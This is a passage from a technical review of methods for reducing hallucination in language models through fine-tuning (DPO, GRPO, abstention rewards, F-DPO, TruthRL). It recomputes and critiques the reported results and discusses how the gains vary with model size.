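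The conference version of the paper reports that the tuned Llama-2 7B had an error rate 53% lower than Llama-2-Chat's on biographies and 50% lower on medical questions. The first preprint gave 58% and 40%. Calculating the reductions from the conference version's averages gives the reported 50% for medical questions but 47% for biographies.

| Llama-2 7B after | Biographies: correct / false claims per answer | Error rate | Medical answers: correct / false claims per answer | Error rate |
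|---|---|---|---|---|
| supervised fine-tuning only | 13.5 / 6.5 | 31.3% | 10.7 / 6.2 | 37.3% |
| the same, then DPO with Wikipedia labels | 19.3 / 2.8 | 12.0% | 13.3 / 3.0 | 19.1% |
| the same, then DPO with confidence labels | 11.7 / 3.5 | 21.7% | 12.9 / 5.3 | 29.4% |
| Meta's chat training (Llama-2-Chat) | 21.4 / 6.3 | 22.6% | 9.6 / 6.7 | 38.1% |
| chat training, then DPO with Wikipedia labels | 20.0 / 4.4 | 17.9% | 11.9 / 6.2 | 33.3% |

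With Wikipedia labels, the model made fewer false claims and more correct ones than after supervised fine-tuning alone, so it did not just say less. The training pairs did not include the people and conditions in the test, so training cannot have taught the model facts about them. The model must have made better use of facts from pretraining. Some of the measured gain may be an artefact, because the same kind of checker produced the labels and counted the errors in the test.

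The 53% figure also comes from comparing a base model specialized in a single type of answer with a general assistant. When Tian and colleagues applied the method to Llama-2-Chat itself, the error rate fell by 21% on biographies and 13% on medical questions. When they trained the chat model on one of these tasks and tested it on the other, the reductions were only 10% and 4%. These smaller figures better indicate how the method affects a finished assistant.

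Other researchers who reran the recipe also found smaller gains. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) used the same base model, Llama-2 7B, and the same kind of Wikipedia score. Its error rate on biographies fell from 62.1% to 58.4%, a 6% reduction. The test covered a different set of people, and the starting error rate was twice as high, so the model probably had fewer correct facts to draw on. *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) applied factuality tuning to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained as an assistant, and the average error rate on three tests fell by 2%. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) trained Alibaba's Qwen3 models with DPO on similar labels and reduced the share of false claims by 14% at 8B and 11% at 4B. All three groups were developing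 their own methods and may have tuned this one less carefully. Even so, text models of about the same size did not reliably show the same gain.

Wen and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning for Hallucination (RLFH), gives feedback on each statement in an answer. The model being trained splits its answer into statements, compares each one with passages retrieved from Wikipedia, and sorts it into one of five classes from correct to wrong, with separate classes for hedged statements. It also rates how informative each statement is. The model can judge its own output because reading the passages is easier than recalling the facts. The reward or penalty for truth goes to the last token of each statement, so a false date can lower the reward without affecting the true sentence before it. A second reward, for informativeness, grows with the logarithm of the information in a sentence, so adding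 more claims increases it only slightly, while an empty sentence lowers it.

After training on 10,000 general-knowledge questions, the average error rate on three tests fell from 36.1% to 31.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 36.2% to 33.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, relative reductions of 13% and 8%. Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model not used in training, judged the test answers, which makes these gains less likely to reflect the training judge's mistakes. But part of the gain on biographies came from declining to answer. Qwen2.5-7B responded to 59% of the biography prompts after training, down from 73%. If declined prompts counted as zero, training would have lowered its biography score from 34% to 31% but raised Llama's from 41% to 44%.

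### The model's own confidence

Labels from Wikipedia require an article on the subject. Tian and colleagues therefore also tested labels that need no outside source. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. Llama-1 7B answers the question 20 times, and a program groups the answers that mean the same. If the groups have shares $p_1,\dots,p_k$, the claim receives one of two scores:

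$$\text{maximum confidence}=\max_i p_i, \qquad \text{expected confidence}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i^2.$$

For a model that answers 1955 70% of the time and 1953 30% of the time, the scores are 0.70 and 0.58. The method depends on the model being calibrated, which means, for example, that about 70% of the claims it gives a probability of 70% are true. For such a model, the expected confidence is the chance that a randomly drawn answer to the question is correct.

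Under these formulas, neither score depends on the year the biography gave, so a biography that gives 1953 and one that gives 1955 receive the same score for that claim. Answers therefore score higher when they keep to subjects on which the model is consistent, and a misconception that the model repeats every time scores as well as a fact.

The biography results fit this reading. With maximum confidence as the label, false claims fell from 6.5 to 3.5 per biography, but correct claims also fell, from 13.5 to 11.7. The model mostly left out what it was unsure of. In medical answers, correct claims rose from 10.7 to 12.9, so omission does not explain the whole effect. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-Chat with the confidence labels, the error rate fell by only 9% on biographies and 2% on medical questions.

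The two kinds of label also affected style differently. GPT-4 compared 100 answers from each tuned model with answers from a model given only supervised fine-tuning. It judged the confidence-trained model's answers more fluent in 75% to 80% of cases, and the Wikipedia-trained model's answers more fluent in only 33%. The Wikipedia labels, which improved accuracy most, seem to have made the text less fluent, at least in GPT-4's judgement.

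### Training on facts that are new to the model

Wikipedia could help not only to label answers but also to write better ones for the model to imitate. Lin and colleagues tested this on Llama-2 7B. They let the model consult retrieved documents while it wrote biographies of 500 people, which raised the share of supported claims from 39.1% to 55.4%. They then trained the same model on these biographies to write without documents, and tested it on 183 other people.

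| Training of Llama-2 7B | Supported claims | Correct / false claims per biography |
|---|---|---|
| none | 39.1% | 14.4 / 22.0 |
| supervised, on the model's own biographies | 37.9% | 13.4 / 21.8 |
| supervised, on biographies written with documents | 35.7% | 13.5 / 23.7 |
| DPO, own biographies ranked by truth | 41.6% | 15.4 / 20.7 |
| DPO, biographies written with documents preferred to own | 23.5% | 12.7 / 34.9 |

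Training on the more accurate, document-based answers made the model less truthful. The difference was only about two points in supervised fine-tuning, but it was large in DPO, where the model trained to prefer document-based biographies made 35 false claims per biography, against 21 for the model trained on its own biographies ranked by truth. Lin and colleagues argue that because the documents contain facts the model never learned, training it to produce them teaches it to state things it doesn't know.

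Imitation of style may also have contributed to the DPO result. In every pair, the preferred text came from one source and the rejected text from another, so the model could lower its loss by copying surface features of the document-based biographies, such as dense detail. After this training it made about 48 claims per biography, up from 36, and nearly all of the additional claims were false. In the pairs ranked by the Wikipedia score, both texts came from the model itself and differed less in style, so truth mattered more in the comparison.

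*FLAME* left open what happens inside the model. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, studied one part of the problem, which is how fine-tuning makes a model lose facts it had already learned. They count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the question correctly before fine-tuning. Most of their figures come from Qwen 2.5-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and they report the same trends for Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B.

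They first asked the model many questions under varied prompts to find out which facts it knew. They then fine-tuned it on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tracked its accuracy on known facts left out of the training data. Accuracy peaked at 93% while the model was learning the question format, then dropped by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy ended at 96%, so fine-tuning itself did little harm and the damage came from learning new facts.

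Kaplan and colleagues compared three explanations. Fine-tuning might teach the model to answer whether or not it knows, new facts might use up limited storage, or new facts might interfere with similar old ones. They invented places and assigned them to real countries. Some had names assembled from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. The model learned both kinds completely. Learning a million name-like places lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while learning a million coded places lowered it by at most 4. Since both sets contained equally many unknown facts, a shortage of storage cannot explain the gap, and a general habit of answering does not easily explain it either. With 10,000 places and four degrees of resemblance to real names, the loss rose steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the resemblance increased.

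A simple model of memory shows why resemblance should matter. It represents each subject, such as Milan, by a vector $k$ and each possible answer, such as Italy, by a vector $u$. One training step on a new fact with subject $k_{\text{new}}$ and answer $a$ then changes the score of any answer $y$ for an old subject $k_{\text{old}}$ by

$$\Delta s_y=\eta\,\langle u_y,\;u_a-\bar u\rangle\,\langle k_{\text{new}},k_{\text{old}}\rangle .$$

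Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\bar u$ is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets measure how closely two vectors align. The first bracket gives the direction in which the step pushes the answers, and the second gives how much of that push reaches the old subject. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, because Bergadena and Milan have similar vectors. A random code's vector is less similar to Milan's, so learning that the code is in Greece interferes less with what the model knows about Milan. Kaplan and colleagues treat the formula as a qualitative account of which facts degrade more, not a prediction of exact amounts.

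Their main remedy, self-distillation, adds a penalty for moving away from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of the model. With it, accuracy on known facts fell by about 2 points rather than 15, and the model still learned almost all the new facts. Updating only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, also protected the old facts, but the model learned only about 1% of the new ones. Both remedies also reduced forgetting when the model was trained on ordinary instruction data. Accuracy on known facts fell by 7.4 points with standard fine-tuning, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training. A judge model preferred 50.5%, 52.3% and 47.2% of the answers respectively, compared with 38.8% before training.

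Self-distillation uses the same kind of KL penalty as RLHF, which suggests that the penalty may also keep a model from forgetting facts during training on feedback. But Kaplan and colleagues tested self-distillation only in supervised fine-tuning. Their measure also leaves out questions that the model could never answer. Lin and colleagues' explanation, that training teaches the model to state facts it hasn't learned, may still be right for those questions.

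Lin and colleagues' solution was to avoid unfamiliar text. Their full method, FLAME, first sorts prompts by whether they call for facts. The model learns from its own answers to factual prompts and from human answers to the rest. DPO then combines ordinary preference pairs with pairs ranked by truth. When they tested FLAME on Llama-2 70B, 47.9% of the claims in biographies were supported, compared with 42.3% after the standard procedure, and a judge model rated the two equally helpful. Using only the pairs ranked by truth in DPO gave 47.1%, but that model won 40.8% of comparisons with the standard one. It made fewer false claims, but also fewer correct ones (20 per biography against 25).

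### A pass or fail for the whole answer

Chen and colleagues use a simpler label. Their binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR) is 1 if a judge model finds no contradiction between an answer and retrieved web passages, and 0 if it finds any. The training prompts are real user requests that call for facts. A search engine supplies up to ten web pages for each prompt in advance, and the judge, Qwen3-32B, reads the whole answer alongside the eight most relevant passages. Judging the whole answer at once makes training two to four times as fast as with a claim-by-claim reward.

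Training uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt and learns from the differences between their rewards. If answer $i$ has reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)},$$

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the group. Answers with a positive advantage become more probable and the others less so. If two of eight answers pass, each of the two has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the other six has one of −0.58. Because the model writes new answers throughout training, the data remain on-policy, whereas DPO pairs date from before training.

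On long answers, training cut the average share of false claims from 61.9% to 37.5% for Qwen3-8B and from 66.2% to 37.7% for Qwen3-4B, relative reductions of 39% and 43%. In biographies, Qwen3-8B improved by leaving out false claims. It made 30.0 claims per biography before training and 13.6 afterwards, but the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after), so false claims fell from about 21 to 5.

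Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with two other rewards. Using a judge's rating of overall quality raised the share of false claims in long answers to 65.4%, which supports the view that general preference labels don't reliably favour true answers. Using the share of supported claims lowered it to 40.6%, almost as far as Binary RAR did. But it also lowered the win rate on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers to everyday instructions, from 54.7% to 42.2%, compared with 53.9% for Binary RAR. A model can raise its share of supported claims by adding safe, trivial statements, but under a pass-or-fail rule an answer that contains an error fails no matter how many of these it adds.

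Such a rule favours short answers, because each additional claim could be wrong, and the KL penalty has to counteract this. In one comparison, a KL coefficient of 0.001 led to very short, uninformative answers, and 0.003 prevented them. The main 8B run used 0.001 without this problem, so the right value probably has to be found for each model.

Training barely changed the models' average scores on ten tests of other skills, which covered instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and coding. The 8B model's average went from 61.6 to 62.2, and the 4B model's from 58.7 to 58.2. This is partly because Chen and colleagues stopped training when a score on any of these tests had dropped by more than 10%. That safeguard did not cover skills outside the ten tests.

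On short questions, the model gave fewer wrong answers after training because it abstained more often. The 8B model's wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and from 50.0% to 28.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The paper's summary reports these reductions as 44.4% and 21.7%, but those are percentage points, and the relative reductions are 62% and 43%. After training, the model abstained on 55.2% of the PopQA questions and 27.5% of the GPQA questions. Correct answers fell slightly, from about 20% to 18% on PopQA and from about 49% to 44% on GPQA. When the prompt required an answer to every question, accuracy was almost the same before and after training, which confirms that the model's knowledge had changed little.

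"I don't know" doesn't contradict any document, so it receives the same reward as a correct answer. A model that abstained on every question would always receive the maximum reward. The KL penalty and early stopping made that outcome less likely here, but models in other experiments have ended up abstaining on everything.

### Rewards for abstaining and collapse into refusal

A common reward design gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a false answer, which matches the previous section's scoring rule with a confidence threshold of 50%. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, tested this reward on two models with Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google. They compared it with a plain reward for correct answers and with their own method.

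| Reward | Llama-3.1-8B: correct / abstained / false | Qwen2.5-7B: correct / abstained / false |
|---|---|---|
| no training | 38.7% / 6.0% / 55.3% | 23.0% / 32.5% / 44.5% |
| 1 if correct, otherwise 0 | 56.3% / 0% / 43.7% | 37.0% / 0% / 63.0% |
| three-valued | 34.9% / 53.6% / 11.5% | 11.9% / 83.0% / 5.1% |
| KARL | 42.7% / 40.6% / 16.7% | 26.3% / 49.5% / 24.2% |

The plain reward produced the most correct answers and eliminated abstention in both models. It also raised Qwen's share of false answers from 44.5% to 63.0%, which is largely consistent with Kalai and colleagues' argument about scoring. With the three-valued reward, Qwen instead abstained on 83% of the questions and gave about half as many correct answers as before training.

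With some settings the three-valued reward drove abstention to 100%. The cause lies in the way GRPO compares answers. Early in training, many groups contain false answers and abstentions but no correct answer. If a share $q$ of such a group abstains, the advantage of abstaining is

$$A_{\text{abstain}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}},$$

which is always positive. The reward for abstaining does not appear in the formula, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. Any reward above that for a false answer, however small, gives the same push towards abstention. Once every answer in every group is an abstention, all rewards are equal, all advantages are zero, and the model stops learning. Gao and colleagues call this the abstention trap.

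The same cancellation probably explains a result in *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B as a search agent, a model that looks things up over several steps before answering. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a false one, and a fixed amount for a refusal. When the refusal reward was 0, the agent answered 49.3% of questions correctly and refused 1.7%. When it was 0.05, the agent refused 99.9% and answered none correctly.

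This collapse occurred only when reinforcement learning started from the untrained agent. When the agent was first trained on 5,000 search examples from a stronger model, a refusal reward of 0.2 led it to refuse 23.9% of questions, and it still answered 48.8% of all questions correctly. A more skilled agent produces more groups with at least one correct answer. In those groups, a small refusal reward is usually below the average, so refusing gets a negative advantage. The starting accuracy therefore matters at least as much as the size of the reward.

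KARL avoids this problem by making the reward depend on the group of answers to each question. If at least one answer in the group is correct, the method treats the question as one the model can answer, so correct answers receive a reward of 1, while abstentions and false answers receive −1. If no answer is correct, abstentions receive 1 and false answers receive −1. In the first stage of training, half of the questions use the plain reward, under which a group without a correct answer has no effect, so the model can improve its accuracy before it learns to abstain. In the second stage, all questions use the group-dependent reward.

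This test of what a model knows also counts lucky guesses. If the model has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly, a group of eight answers contains a correct one 57% of the time. In those groups the model loses reward for abstaining, so KARL encourages some guessing that the three-valued reward would discourage.

On Natural Questions, KARL lowered false answers by 38.6 percentage points for Llama and 20.3 for Qwen, relative reductions of 70% and 46%. Abstentions rose by 34.6 and 17.0 points, and correct answers by 4.0 and 3.3, so most of the reduction came from abstaining. Llama's accuracy was also 13.6 points lower with KARL than with the plain reward. By the scoring rule from the previous section, KARL is the best of the three rewards if the penalty for a false answer is between about 0.5 and 1.5 points for Llama, or about 0.3 and 0.75 for Qwen. Below these ranges the plain reward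 scores higher, and above them the three-valued reward does.

The accuracy gains under the plain reward show that this kind of training can also improve recall. Llama's accuracy on BioASQ, a biomedical test, rose from 55.8% to 66.0%, although Gao and colleagues trained it only on Natural Questions. Those general questions are unlikely to have taught it much biomedicine, so it probably became better at retrieving facts or choosing among candidate answers. KARL raised accuracy on BioASQ less, to 57.7%, but reduced false answers from 43.9% to 9.5%.

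Learned abstention also spread to reasoning tasks. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of hard reasoning problems, KARL raised Llama's abstentions from 2.1% to 11.3% and lowered its accuracy from 64.3% to 62.5%, while the three-valued reward lowered accuracy to 53.4%. Both methods slightly raised accuracy on school mathematics. Supervised training generalized much worse. R-Tuning, an older method that trains a model to imitate "I don't know" on questions it tends to get wrong, made Llama abstain on 87.8% of questions in ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, and its accuracy fell from 81.7% to 10.3%.

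Zhang and colleagues instead adjust the refusal reward to each question. They estimate the agent's chance $p$ of answering correctly, then set the reward for refusing to $1-p^{\gamma}$, with a lower limit on $p$. If the estimate is right, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing when $p$ is greater than $1-p^{\gamma}$. This threshold is 50% when $\gamma=1$ and about 25% when $\gamma=0.2$, so a smaller $\gamma$ makes the agent answer more often. A further term lowers the refusal reward whenever the agent refuses more than expected.

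With $\gamma=0.2$ and prior training on search examples, refusals rose from 1.2% to 19.2% and correct answers fell from 55.2% to 52.9%. Wrong answers fell from about 44% to 28%, a relative reduction of roughly 36%. Without the prior training, wrong answers fell by about 40%, accuracy fell by 3.4 points, and the agent no longer collapsed into refusal.

A model can also lose the ability to abstain. When Gao and colleagues used only the plain reward in KARL's first stage, Llama stopped abstaining altogether, and the second stage could not restore abstention. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model still produces, and Llama no longer produced any abstentions to reward. The same abstention reward can therefore affect two models very differently, depending on how often each answers correctly and how often it abstains before training.

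## Larger text models: what changes with size

Researchers can isolate the effect of size only by running the same fine-tuning recipe on several models that differ in little else. Chaduvula and colleagues tried this in January 2026 with seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, but the models also differed in family and generation.

### One recipe on seven models

F-DPO (factuality-aware DPO) starts from Skywork, a public collection of about 80,000 answer pairs that people and language models had ranked. GPT-4o-mini gave every answer a label $h$, 0 for factual and 1 for hallucinated. It was instructed to label even vague or incomplete answers as hallucinated. A language model produced more false answers by rewriting correct ones to include two or three subtle errors each.

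F-DPO then changes standard DPO in two ways. Label flipping swaps the answers in a pair when the preferred one is false and the rejected one is true, so the pair about Australia's capital now teaches "Canberra". Of the final 45,000 pairs, 20,000 set a true answer against a false one, 15,000 contain two true answers, and 10,000 contain two false ones. For the 20,000 mixed pairs, F-DPO also adds a margin $\lambda$ to the loss:

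$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m-\lambda\,\Delta h)\big)\big],\qquad \Delta h=h_l-h_w .$$

Here $m$ is the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss, which measures how far training has shifted the policy towards the preferred answer. The labels of the preferred and rejected answers are $h_w$ and $h_l$, so $\Delta h$ is 1 for a mixed pair and 0 for any other pair.

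The margin changes the weight that a training step gives each pair, $\sigma(\beta(\lambda\,\Delta h-m))$. In standard DPO, the weight starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the model learns the pair. With $\beta=0.1$, a common choice (Chaduvula and colleagues do not report theirs), it falls to 0.05 by the time $m$ reaches 30. With $\lambda=100$ and the same $\beta$, the weight of a mixed pair starts at 0.99995 and is still 0.999 at that point, so each mixed pair keeps almost its full weight throughout training. The weight cannot exceed 1, which also explains why Chaduvula and colleagues saw little benefit from margins above 100.

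The same formula explains the result of a side experiment that used the margin without flipping. For a pair in the wrong order, $\Delta h$ is −1 and the weight is close to zero, so pairs that would train the model toward a falsehood have almost no effect. On Qwen3-8B, the hallucination rate was 30.2% with standard DPO, 28.0% with flipping alone, 15.0% with the margin alone and 8.4% with both.

For the main test, GPT-4o-mini scored answers to held-out prompts on a scale from 0 to 10, and answers scoring below 5 counted as hallucinations. The rates below are shares of answers.

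| Model | Untrained | Standard DPO | F-DPO | Change from untrained | Change from standard DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% | −89% | −90% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% | −6% | −26% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% | −80% | −72% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% | −40% | −47% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% | −55% | −66% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% | +18% | −18% |
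| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% | −31% | −25% |

Chaduvula and colleagues' claim that F-DPO improves all seven models is true only in comparison with standard DPO, because Gemma-2-2B hallucinated more after F-DPO than before any training. Standard DPO on these preferences raised the hallucination rate in five of the seven models, so part of F-DPO's benefit is that it prevents increases the preference data would otherwise cause.

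The changes in the Gemma results are also too small to interpret either way. All the rates in the table are multiples of 0.2%, as they would be with 500 test prompts. If there were 500, Gemma-2-9B went from 36 hallucinated answers to 34 and Gemma-2-2B went from 49 to 58, changes that a different sample of prompts could easily reverse.

### Do larger models gain more from F-DPO?

Chaduvula and colleagues also claim that larger models gain more, because they have more stored knowledge for the method to bring out. Within the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, the larger models did have larger relative reductions. But the three Qwen models come from three generations and the two Llama models from two, and newer generations differ in training data as well as size. Only the two Gemma models are from the same generation, and the differences between them could be due to chance.

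The pattern does not hold across model families. Gemma-2-9B gained far less than Llama-3.2-1B, which is about a ninth of its size. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B started from the same rate, but Gemma improved by 6% and Qwen by 89%, so the starting rate does not explain the difference. Something about the families probably matters more here than size, perhaps how closely the Skywork answers resemble what each model would have written.

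GPT-4o-mini's scoring raises further doubts. The model both labelled the training data and graded the test, so its blind spots affect both, although its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.8 on a sample. In two published examples, it gave a factuality score of 1 to answers that complied with requests to break encryption and to hide a divorce from the authorities. It gave 8 or 9 to the F-DPO answers, which objected to the requests. Some of the measured fall in hallucination may therefore reflect greater caution about harmful requests.

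There is another reason for caution about Qwen3-8B's result. Its untrained rate of 42.4% is nearly as high as a one-billion-parameter model's, yet the same judge found hallucinations in only 1.7% of its answers to AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. The held-out prompts, or the form of the model's answers to them, may have caused many of the low scores.

On AlpacaEval, the hallucination rate fell in four models after F-DPO and rose in three. The largest relative fall was in Gemma-2-9B, from 2.3% to 1.1%, while the rate in Qwen3-8B rose from 1.7% to 3.0%. These results show no advantage for larger models, though at rates this low most of the changes amount to a handful of answers. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Chaduvula and colleagues report results only for Qwen2.5-14B. Its accuracy in picking the one true answer rose from 50.0% to 58.5% with F-DPO and fell to 47.2% with standard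 DPO.

### Rewards for "I don't know" at different sizes

Unlike F-DPO, some other recipes reward abstention directly, and their results suggest a different conclusion. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen3-4B with GRPO on multiple-choice medical questions with four options plus "I don't know". A correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer earned −1, and abstaining earned a fixed reward $r$ that they varied between runs.

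Such a reward sets a confidence threshold for answering, as a benchmark's penalty for errors does. By the reasoning in *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a model earns more reward on average by answering than by abstaining when its chance of being right is above $(1+r)/2$. The second column below shows this threshold.

| Reward $r$ | Answering pays above | Granite 2B: correct / abstained / false | Qwen 4B: correct / abstained / false |
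|---|---|---|---|
| no training | – | 44.8% / 6.6% / 48.6% | 65.4% / 7.3% / 27.3% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% / 0% / 50.8% | 60.6% / 0% / 39.3% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% / 7.0% / 46.4% | 60.0% / 6.5% / 33.3% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0% / 78.0% / 6.0% | 55.7% / 16.0% / 27.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 100% / 0% | 48.0% / 41.0% / 10.3% |

Jha and colleagues conclude that larger models cope better with rewards for abstaining, which they attribute to better internal calibration. The difference may simply reflect how accurate the models were before training, when Granite was right on about 48% of the questions it attempted and Qwen on about 71%. Abstaining earns more than answering only when a model's chance of being right is below a threshold set by the reward. When that threshold is 50%, the typical question is just below it for Granite and well above it for Qwen, so Granite learns to abstain and Qwen mostly keeps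 answering. When the reward for abstaining is −0.5, the threshold is 25%, the success rate of blind guessing among four options, and neither model abstains.

Which model looks better depends on the abstention reward. With a reward of zero, false answers fell by 88% in the smaller model and barely changed in the larger one. With a reward of 0.3, they fell by 62% in the larger model, which still answered almost half of the questions correctly, while the smaller one stopped answering. The two models come from different companies, and Jha and colleagues tested them on only about 100 questions, so each figure is uncertain by up to ten percentage points. The experiment shows that an abstention reward tuned on one model cannot simply be reused on a more accurate one, whatever their sizes.

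Pan and colleagues propose adjusting the reward for abstaining to the model's accuracy. In each group of answers, they estimate $\hat p$, the share of attempts that are correct, and treat $1-2\hat p$ as the right reward for abstaining. It is 1 if every attempt fails and −1 if every attempt succeeds. GRPO compares each answer with the group's average, so using this reward directly would shrink the advantage of a rare correct answer to a hard question. They therefore compute the advantages with the usual three-valued reward and add the correction only to the advantages of abstentions. The gain over the plain three-valued reward was small. The quality of abstention improved on 17 of 31 test sets, in single runs. Both trained models had 8 billion parameters, so nobody knows yet whether the correction makes the method easier to transfer between model sizes.

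### Abstention training from 3 to 70 billion parameters

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of sizes. The models were trained using GRPO with the three-valued reward on CRAG, a set of factual questions. In this experiment, the model could read retrieved documents before answering. The paper reports the hallucination rate as a share of all questions, and a truthfulness score equal to the share of correct answers minus the share of false ones. The shares of correct answers and abstentions can be calculated from these two figures.

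| Model | Before: correct / abstained / false | After: correct / abstained / false | Relative reduction in false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.1% / 9.5% / 45.4% | 38.1% / 45.7% / 16.2% | 64% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 47.0% / 7.9% / 45.1% | 48.9% / 29.6% / 21.5% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.0% / 12.6% / 38.4% | 50.4% / 32.3% / 17.3% | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.8% / 7.7% / 43.5% | 56.6% / 24.0% / 19.4% | 55% |
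| Qwen2.5-32B | 56.2% / 16.7% / 27.1% | 58.2% / 23.6% / 18.2% | 33% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.5% / 15.1% / 26.4% | 57.9% / 24.8% / 17.3% | 34% |

The three Qwen2.5 models belong to the same generation of the same family, which makes them a better test of size than anything in the F-DPO experiment. The relative reduction falls from 64% for the 3B model to 33% for the 32B model. The Llama models show a similar drop between 8 and 70 billion parameters, although they come from three releases. The reduction for the 70B model was 27%, averaged over CRAG and three other question sets. Wei and colleagues also describe the gain as larger for smaller models, while Chaduvula and colleagues say F-DPO helps larger models more.

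Errors in the reference answers explain little of this trend, although they can make improvement look smaller in better models. Such errors would raise every model's final measured rate of false answers by a similar amount. Qwen2.5-7B started 11 points above Qwen2.5-32B and finished about a point below it, so the smaller model really did reduce its false answers more.

Part of the difference comes from the denominator. Dividing errors by attempted questions gives reductions of 41% for the 3B Qwen model, 42% for the 7B model and 27% for the 32B model. The 3B model's lead over the 7B model disappears because it came from abstaining on nearly half of the questions, which also lowered its correct answers by 7 points. The 32B model still improves least, but its error rate after training is the lowest. About 24% of its attempted answers were false, compared with 26% for the 7B model and 30% for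 the 3B model.

A fixed threshold of 50% could also produce this pattern. A larger model is more likely wrong than right on fewer questions, so the reward favors abstaining less often. The model still gives many false answers to questions on which it is 60% or 70% confident, and the reward encourages it to keep answering them. A stricter penalty might reduce the larger models' errors further but also lose some correct answers. Wei and colleagues varied the reward for abstaining only on the 8B model.

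Results at this scale also depend heavily on the grader. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model judge with a rule-based program, the 8B model abstained on about 96% of the questions and answered none correctly. Such a program marks correct answers wrong when their wording is unexpected, so the model learns to avoid questions it can answer. Their main judge appears to have been Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model in the table before this fine-tuning. It compared answers with references, so it did not have to rely on its own knowledge.

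Evidence on the effect of size is more limited for other training methods. Binary RAR worked about as well on Qwen3-4B as on Qwen3-8B, and FLAME's gain over the standard procedure on Llama-2 70B was about 10%. The largest model in any of these experiments has 70 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as DeepSeek-V3, so the results don't show what the same training would do at several hundred billion. Only the Qwen2.5 experiments compare models of the same family and generation across at least a tenfold range of sizes.

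### Knowledge, confidence and fewer mistakes

Three things that change as models grow could affect the gain, though not all in the same direction. The first is that a larger model has stored more facts, so training has more to bring out. If this mattered most, the share of correct answers should rise more in larger models. In the TruthRL results, it changed by −7.0, +1.4 and +2.0 points for Qwen at 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters, which weakly fits that prediction. For Llama, it rose by 1.9 points at 3 billion and 7.8 at 8 billion, but fell by 0.6 at 70 billion. Retrieved documents supplied many of the facts in that experiment, so it is a poor test of the effect of stored knowledge.

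Better calibration should also help. Training can remove false answers without losing true ones only if the model's confidence differs between the two. The smallest Qwen model lost about one correct answer for every four false ones it avoided, while the 7B and 32B models lost none overall. This is consistent with larger models being better calibrated, but the 3B Llama also lost none.

When a model makes fewer errors, its answers provide less training signal. If its error rate $e$ is the same for every question, the probability that two answers to a question form a useful pair, one true and one false, is $2e(1-e)$. That is 48% at an error rate of 40%, 18% at 10%, and 4% at 2%, so as errors become rarer, a developer has to generate and check far more answers to collect the same number of pairs. In GRPO, a group of answers that are all correct provides no training signal. If the model is right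 95% of the time on a question, about two thirds of its groups of eight will be all correct. Developers can make up for the shortage by deliberately inserting errors, as in F-DPO, but those errors are off-policy, meaning the model didn't produce them itself.

### A reward model that does not grow with the policy

The judge or reward model has to be good enough to find the mistakes of the model it trains. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train GLM models of 9, about 32 and about 200 billion parameters, using the same reward model for each size. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on tests of mathematics, programming and science fell from 4.4 percentage points for the smallest model to 1.9 for the largest. With a 200-billion-parameter reward model, the gain also shrank as the trained model grew.

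These are absolute gains, and larger models have fewer errors left to remove. The 9B model started at an average of about 32% correct, so a gain of 4.4 points removed about 6.5% of its errors. A gain of 1.9 points would remove the same share of the 200B model's errors only if that model had started at about 71%. A difference that large seems unlikely on such hard tests, so the relative gain probably shrank too. Hou and colleagues suspect inaccurate rewards are the cause. During training, the reward kept rising long after scores on most of the reasoning tests had levelled off.

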